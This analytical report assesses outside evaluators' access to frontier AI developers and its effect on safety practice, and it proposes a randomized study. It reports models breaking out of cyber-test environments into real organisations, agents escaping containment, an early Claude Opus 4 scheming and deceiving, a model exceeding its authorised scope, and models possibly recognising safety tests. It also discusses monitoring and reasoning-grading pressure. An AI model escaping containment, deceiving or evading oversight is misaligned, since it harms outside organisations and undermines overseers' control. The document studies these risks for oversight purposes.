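A model's behaviour can change even when its weights stay the same. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes in what surrounds a model, such as its standing instructions, filters, tools, memory or the rules that route questions between models. A company could keep the same weights but relax a filter the day after the assessment ended. The evaluator therefore needs a record of these settings, and her report should state which changes would make its conclusions out of date.

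Hardware attestation gives stronger evidence. A chip produces a signed statement of which software it has loaded, and the evaluator can compare this with the software she tested. She has to trust the chip and its maker. At AAL-4, auditors would also take some chips apart to look for tampering.

### What security costs in reliability

Many measures that protect a developer's secrets also give it more control over the evaluator. A secure room at the company keeps sensitive material on the premises, but an evaluator can work there only while her pass is valid and the building is open. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators and keeping them apart from unrelated work. According to Reuters, companies and evaluators discussed having company employees observe embedded teams. An observer learns what the team is looking for, so it would be better if he came from the security department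 and was forbidden to share what he learns with the staff under assessment.

Company laptops have a similar drawback, because the developer can lock them or read their activity logs. But developers have reason to worry about evaluators' security. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. If evaluators use company hardware, the contract could require that two senior people approve any suspension of access and that the company explain it within a day.

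Evaluators can also divide the work so that few people know any one secret. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This limits leaks, but if only two people may see the material, one illness halves the team. People who each see only part of the evidence may also fail to connect it. The companies and evaluators discussed a stricter rule that would bar anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, that rule could leave some developers without one.

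Unlike most forms of access, privacy-preserving queries hide the evaluator's questions from the developer as well as the developer's secrets from the evaluator. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). After both sides approved the code, the encrypted questions and the model's weights went into a secure enclave at Google, so that Google never saw the questions and AVERI never saw the weights. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. It gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score for Gemini.

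This comes close to an unannounced test of a model, but if an answer suggests a new line of inquiry that needs different code, both sides have to approve that code first. An enclave also can't replace an interview. Brundage and colleagues mention trials of a similar system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but those involved only small models that were not in commercial use.

A liaison officer can save an evaluator days of searching for the right person. But he can become a bottleneck, or lose his job, as Tomek Korbak did after serving as METR's main technical contact at OpenAI. The contract should name a deputy and let the evaluator approach other staff directly, so that access doesn't depend on one employee.

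### When outside tests reached real organisations

To measure how well a model can hack, evaluators have to let it attack something, normally a practice network sealed off from the internet. In 2026, setup mistakes in several of these tests let models reach real organisations. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three organisations during evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

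Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July, a week before the disclosure, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The halt was reasonable, because the models had broken into organisations that never agreed to take part, and another badly configured test could have harmed more of them. But a general halt also stops evaluators whose tests are safe, and this one came when outsiders had especially good reason to want independent evidence of what the models could do.

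The incidents also support other kinds of deeper access. Charnock and colleagues point out that AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI escaped from test environments and reached outside systems before independent evaluators had meaningfully examined the companies' monitoring and containment. An evaluator can read the records of a failed test, or check how a company seals its practice networks, without letting a model attack anything.

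A contract can plan for halts in testing. Either side should be able to stop a dangerous test immediately, without permission. The halt should cover only tests that share the fault that made the test dangerous, while interviews, access to records and ordinary questioning of the model continue. The company should announce the halt within a few days and state what has to change before testing resumes. For cyber tests, one condition could be that someone who didn't build the practice network confirms it is sealed.

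A developer could misuse such a clause to get rid of an unwelcome evaluator. One safeguard is to apply the halt to the developer's own staff too, since a test environment too dangerous for outsiders is usually too dangerous for employees. The evaluator should also get back the days she lost. If the developer wants to launch a model before she can use them, it should wait or tell the public that no outsider has finished testing the model's ability to hack.

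## Has outside access changed developers' safety practice?

An evaluator's finding can lead a developer to repair a fault, correct a document, delay or change a release, or adopt a practice that outlasts the evaluation. There are well-documented cases of repairs and corrections, but few of altered releases or lasting practices. Nearly all the accounts come from the developers and evaluators involved, and both look better if their work seems worthwhile.

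### Faults repaired

In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American testing center, then called CAISI, had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a browser and other software for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent could control the computer it was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had studied the product before its release, but customers were already using the version it attacked.

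Britain's institute started earlier, in May 2025, and had more access. It tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse using helpful-only models, prototypes of the safeguards and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some safeguards so that the testers could attack the others separately. The institute sent more than a dozen reports, and OpenAI said it responded with engineering fixes, changes to how it enforced its policies and further training for its filters. The two sides repeatedly tested and repaired the safeguards, so the repairs have no single date.

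Anthropic similarly reported that government testers disguised harmful conversations so that its filters missed them. It said it redesigned its safeguards to address that whole class of attack instead of blocking only the one example. In 2026, METR's testers also found new weaknesses for Anthropic and OpenAI to repair in how they monitor their own AI agents.

Fixes are the easiest effect to credit to outsiders, because each can be traced to a specific report. But the companies wanted these fixes anyway, since no developer gains from a flaw that lets strangers into its customers' accounts. The cases are therefore weak evidence that outsiders can get a developer to do something it would rather avoid. The companies also describe only the findings they fixed, not those they left alone, so nobody outside can work out what share of findings leads to a fix.

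### Documents corrected

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show in more detail how a developer responds to criticism. For two of the reports, METR published one review of the text it first received and another that took account of Anthropic's revisions. METR (2026) advises readers to start with the first review, which shows what Anthropic would have published without METR's input.

The series began with a report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented it as practice for obligations that the company's safety policy might impose later.

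The most useful exchange was about models' written reasoning. If training rewards or punishes a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to make that reasoning look innocent regardless of what it is doing. Anthropic first told METR that it had put a negligible amount of such pressure on its models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic then revised parts of its report and later published how it had handled the problem in three models.

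Anthropic apparently did not know this about its own training until METR asked. METR could ask because it had a private list of Anthropic's assurances to follow up. To check the other assurances, METR got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it had completed only one interview by publication. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistency.

The table compares the three reviews for which METR recorded the effect of Anthropic's revisions. METR calls an issue significant if it creates real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion.

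| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Automation of research by Claude Opus 4.6 |
| **Significant issues removed** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Significant issues left** | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| **Minor issues removed** | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| **An objection that remained** | A model might pursue bad aims without writing about them | The model may have recognised its safety tests | A staff survey could not show that the risk was very low |
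| **METR's view of the main conclusion** | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed, but relied substantially on other evidence |

The October figures are net, because METR raised some new issues during the process. The May figures count corrections that METR expected but had not yet seen published. The reports differ in scope, so the numbers don't show whether Anthropic was becoming more or less responsive.

In March, the revisions improved Anthropic's explanations more than its evidence. Anthropic had argued that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, and METR objected that earlier stages of training could produce them too. The revisions settled that objection, as well as a complaint that Anthropic had not made clear what abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR rated the same 15 claims before and after the revisions and changed its rating for only one.

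Anthropic's revised report did not resolve the two biggest objections in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR doubted that Anthropic's tests would reveal bad behaviour in a model that knew it was being tested, and it thought there was little evidence of what the model could not do. Answering either objection properly would have taken new experiments. Anthropic probably didn't have time to run them, because it returned the revised report six days after receiving METR's draft review, though that was long enough to rewrite its arguments.

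METR's criticism went furthest in May, when it found that Anthropic's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic went back to those five, and four then gave a negative answer. METR (2026) pointed out that the fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted that person as a no.

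METR expected Anthropic to correct the count, and dropped that objection from its updated review. The correction did little to strengthen the argument. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50%", so even 16 negative answers would have been compatible with a substantial risk. METR accepted that the risk was very low, mainly because of its own tests and months of use without any credible report that the model was automating dangerous research.

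METR had also objected that AI could speed up research dramatically before it could do all of it. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that in its next report, in August, Anthropic said the speed of progress had risen by less than a factor of two. This may have been a response to METR, but Anthropic also had its own reason to measure the speed of progress. It has set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and plans to have much stronger security and monitoring in place by then.

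Rodriguez reports that soon after METR published its November estimate of a roughly twofold speedup, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market debut that it had crossed the threshold. This is the most important change of position in the record, but METR's contribution is unclear. Anthropic cited the expected abilities of its next models and the current pace of progress, and it might have reached the same view after three more months without METR. It said only that it was evaluating the implications, and the admission has not yet led to any reported new precaution.

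In October, METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, and in November it reviewed the section on automated research. Both reviews are too recent to have influenced a later risk report.

Reviewing one chapter of a risk report also leaves the others unchecked. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters against chemical and biological weapons that it had not noticed for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR had not reviewed the previous report's chapters on those weapons, because they were outside its expertise.

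### Releases delayed or changed

No developer is publicly known to have cancelled or postponed a release mainly because of what an outside evaluator found. Claude Opus 4 comes closest. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to release it or even use it internally. Anthropic released a later version in May and said it had largely fixed the problem. But it also said its own staff had seen much the same behaviour in early versions, so it would probably have kept working on the model without Apollo's advice.

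Internal tests have had larger effects. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI dropped the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This shows that a safety finding can stop a commercially important release, but not that an outsider's finding can. Outsiders may have influenced the decision indirectly, since OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after the attack on Hugging Face, which would have made a bad release more damaging than usual.

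METR's reviews of risk reports could not have delayed the release of the models they covered, because customers were already using them. In March, METR counted the weeks of public use without a major incident as evidence that Opus 4.6 was safe. Such reviews can at most influence how the company handles its next model.

The lack of a clear case is only weak evidence that outsiders never affect releases. A developer that repairs a fault between two rounds of testing has changed the release, even if the date stays the same. The British institute's work on OpenAI's safeguards probably changed GPT-5 in this way. A company also has little reason to announce that an outsider persuaded it to cancel a launch it had never publicly scheduled.

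### Practices that last

In March, METR recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all activity in Claude Code, the coding tool its staff use, up from 10%. By August about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, and a second system sent around 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers.

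METR's advice may have contributed to Anthropic's expanded monitoring, but nobody has publicly connected the two. The March and August figures may also describe different systems. Anthropic had other reasons to expand its monitoring, including the growing number of agents and its discovery that its models had broken into outside organisations. Coverage was also incomplete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources among the lapses in the August report.

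The same list raises doubts about what METR's first review achieved. In October 2025 METR had advised Anthropic to avoid unnecessary training pressure on its models' written reasoning, and welcomed the company's plans to do so. Ten months later, Anthropic disclosed that it had exposed that reasoning to grading pressure, "quite a lot" in Mowshowitz's words. Anthropic may have found this because it searched more thoroughly for such errors, which would itself be an improvement. But correcting a document and planning to avoid the pressure evidently didn't prevent it.

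Outside review has itself become a regular practice at Anthropic. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The reviews make it more likely that someone will notice a weak argument, but the number of reviews measures access rather than safety.

### Where embedded evaluation came from

Earlier access may have led to embedded evaluation. By the summer of 2026, METR had completed several projects at Anthropic, and each gave the company experience of what outsiders needed to see and whether they could keep secrets.

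The timing suggests that incidents and political pressure mattered more than outside access. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host resident teams only after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes Amodei's call for slower development, which included the proposal for embedded evaluators, as a response to those incidents. OpenAI had given outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4 without offering to host those outsiders on site.

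Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR deep access for its pilot in early 2026, which allows a rough comparison. Anthropic and OpenAI then had highly public incidents and accepted embedded evaluators, while no comparable agreement at Google or Meta has been reported. Four companies that differ in many other ways are too few to establish the cause. The pattern fits an explanation in which the incidents determined when companies admitted evaluators, and earlier work determined which evaluators they trusted. METR, which had worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI for years, was among the first evaluators each chose.

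Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, argues that investors want to know that a company can control its agents, and that a listing could strengthen the company's incentives to prevent failures. The wish to reassure investors could have encouraged Anthropic to invite evaluators even without an incident.

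### How strong is the causal evidence?

When a developer fixes a problem within a day of a specific outside report, the report almost certainly prompted the fix. Broader claims about safety practice are much harder to support, partly because developers choose whether to grant access. Most of the detailed cases come from Anthropic, which was already writing risk reports and planning for obligations under its own policy. It might have improved its monitoring without any outside evaluator. Companies that refuse access leave almost no record, and comparing them with Anthropic would confuse the effect of access with the effect of being the kind of company that allows it.

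Anthropic also had internal critics. Bowman and colleagues published an internal review alongside METR's in 2025, and METR saw a draft of another internal review in 2026. If METR and the internal reviewers raised the same objection, Anthropic might have made the change without METR, so METR's list of resolved issues could overstate its influence.

The figures also come from interested parties. METR decides what counts as an issue and when Anthropic has dealt with it, and an evaluator looks effective if it finds many problems and gets most of them resolved. Anthropic can resolve an issue by adding evidence or just by claiming less. Claiming less makes the document more honest but doesn't change the model or its safeguards.

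Publicity makes it harder to isolate evaluators' influence. When a developer acts after a public scandal, it faces pressure for the same changes from evaluators' reports, news stories and threats of legislation, and it rarely explains which of them mattered. Practice across the industry is also changing quickly as companies hand more work to agents, so a before-and-after comparison would show plenty of new monitoring even if evaluators had no influence.

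No published study appears to vary how reliable or foreseeable access is and then measure what AI developers do. The experiments in Gujarat did something similar for factories, but the evidence on AI developers consists of individual cases. These cases show that outsiders sometimes find problems that companies then fix, but they can't show whether guaranteed access produces more fixes than access by invitation, or whether unannounced checks lead companies to keep safeguards running between checks.

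### Could access make safety worse?

Outside reviews take time from people who would otherwise be doing safety work. According to passages that Mowshowitz quotes, METR worked most closely on its November assessment with the two Anthropic researchers it believed knew the most about measuring how much AI speeds up research. If each spent half their time on the review for eleven weeks, which is only a guess, it took eleven weeks of expert work in total. Anthropic needed to do some of that work anyway, since its own policy depends on the same measurement. But if a company hosts several evaluators at once, its few specialists could end up answering similar questions for each of them.

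Outside access can also reassure people more than it should. In all three reviews for which METR recorded revisions, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but called important parts of the argument weak. A reader who sees only that an independent group agreed will miss that criticism. The columnist in The Korea Times cites the six embedded researchers as evidence of Anthropic's safety efforts, though their work had barely begun and they had published nothing from it.

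A company might also offer access instead of a safety measure that would demand more of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus to mean that it will host embedded evaluators even if other developers don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic can reasonably say that slowing down alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. Still, evaluators could end up watching a race they have no power to slow, while their presence makes it look better supervised.

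None of this shows that access has done net harm. Anthropic found out about the training pressure on its models because METR asked, and that seems well worth a few weeks of staff time. Access would be less worthwhile if an evaluator took as much time and mostly repeated the company's own tests.

### A study that could find out

There are too few leading developers to assign some to reliable access and others to unreliable access. Researchers could instead randomly assign safety routines within each company. A routine is a repeated task with a deadline, such as reading misuse alerts within a day, writing up incidents within a week, or finishing every required test before an internal release.

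Suppose five developers each name 12 routines. The researchers randomly assign four routines at each company to each of three kinds of check.

| | Can the developer cancel? | Does the developer know the date? |
|---|---|---|
| **Guaranteed and scheduled** | No | Yes, one known month a year |
| **Guaranteed and unannounced** | No | No; every month has a one-in-twelve chance of a check |
| **Cancellable and scheduled** | Yes, without giving a reason | Yes, one known month a year |

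The first and second kinds differ only in whether the developer can foresee the check, while the first and third differ only in whether the evaluator can count on it. Each routine has an average of one planned check a year. The evaluator should examine only the records for the month of the check, because the date would matter much less if the evaluator saw the full year's log.

The main outcome would be the share of tasks that staff finished on time over the whole year, taken from automatic logs. Researchers could also measure how many days a monitoring system was off, how long staff took to fix reported faults, whether the fixes still worked three months later, and how many hours safety staff spent on the evaluators. Those hours would show whether the checks were worth the effort.

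With 20 routines in each group, the study could detect fairly large effects. If the on-time share typically varies by 10 percentage points between routines, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 9 points. Adjusting for each routine's performance in the previous year would lower this to about 6 points if the two years were strongly correlated (0.7). Adding a group with no checks would show whether checks help at all, but it would leave 15 routines in each group and raise the detectable difference from about 6 points to about 7.

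Collecting the logs could itself act as a check on staff, who would know that someone would eventually read them. To limit this, an independent body could hold the logs and give the researchers only totals that don't identify the company. Staff might also neglect one routine to look good on another, so the researchers should assign closely related routines together, even though this makes the effective sample smaller. Only willing companies would take part, so the results would apply to developers like them, and the researchers should publish how many declined or dropped out.

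A smaller study would not need the developers' consent. Independent red-teamers could report every flaw they find in public models as usual, but choose at random, for each flaw, whether to tell the developer the exact retest date or only that they will retest it within 90 days. They would retest every flaw several times, including well after the announced date. If 50% of flaws stayed fixed in one group and 65% in the other, they would need about 170 flaws in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One change to a filter can fix many similar flaws, so they should assign each family of related flaws to a single group and count it as one flaw.
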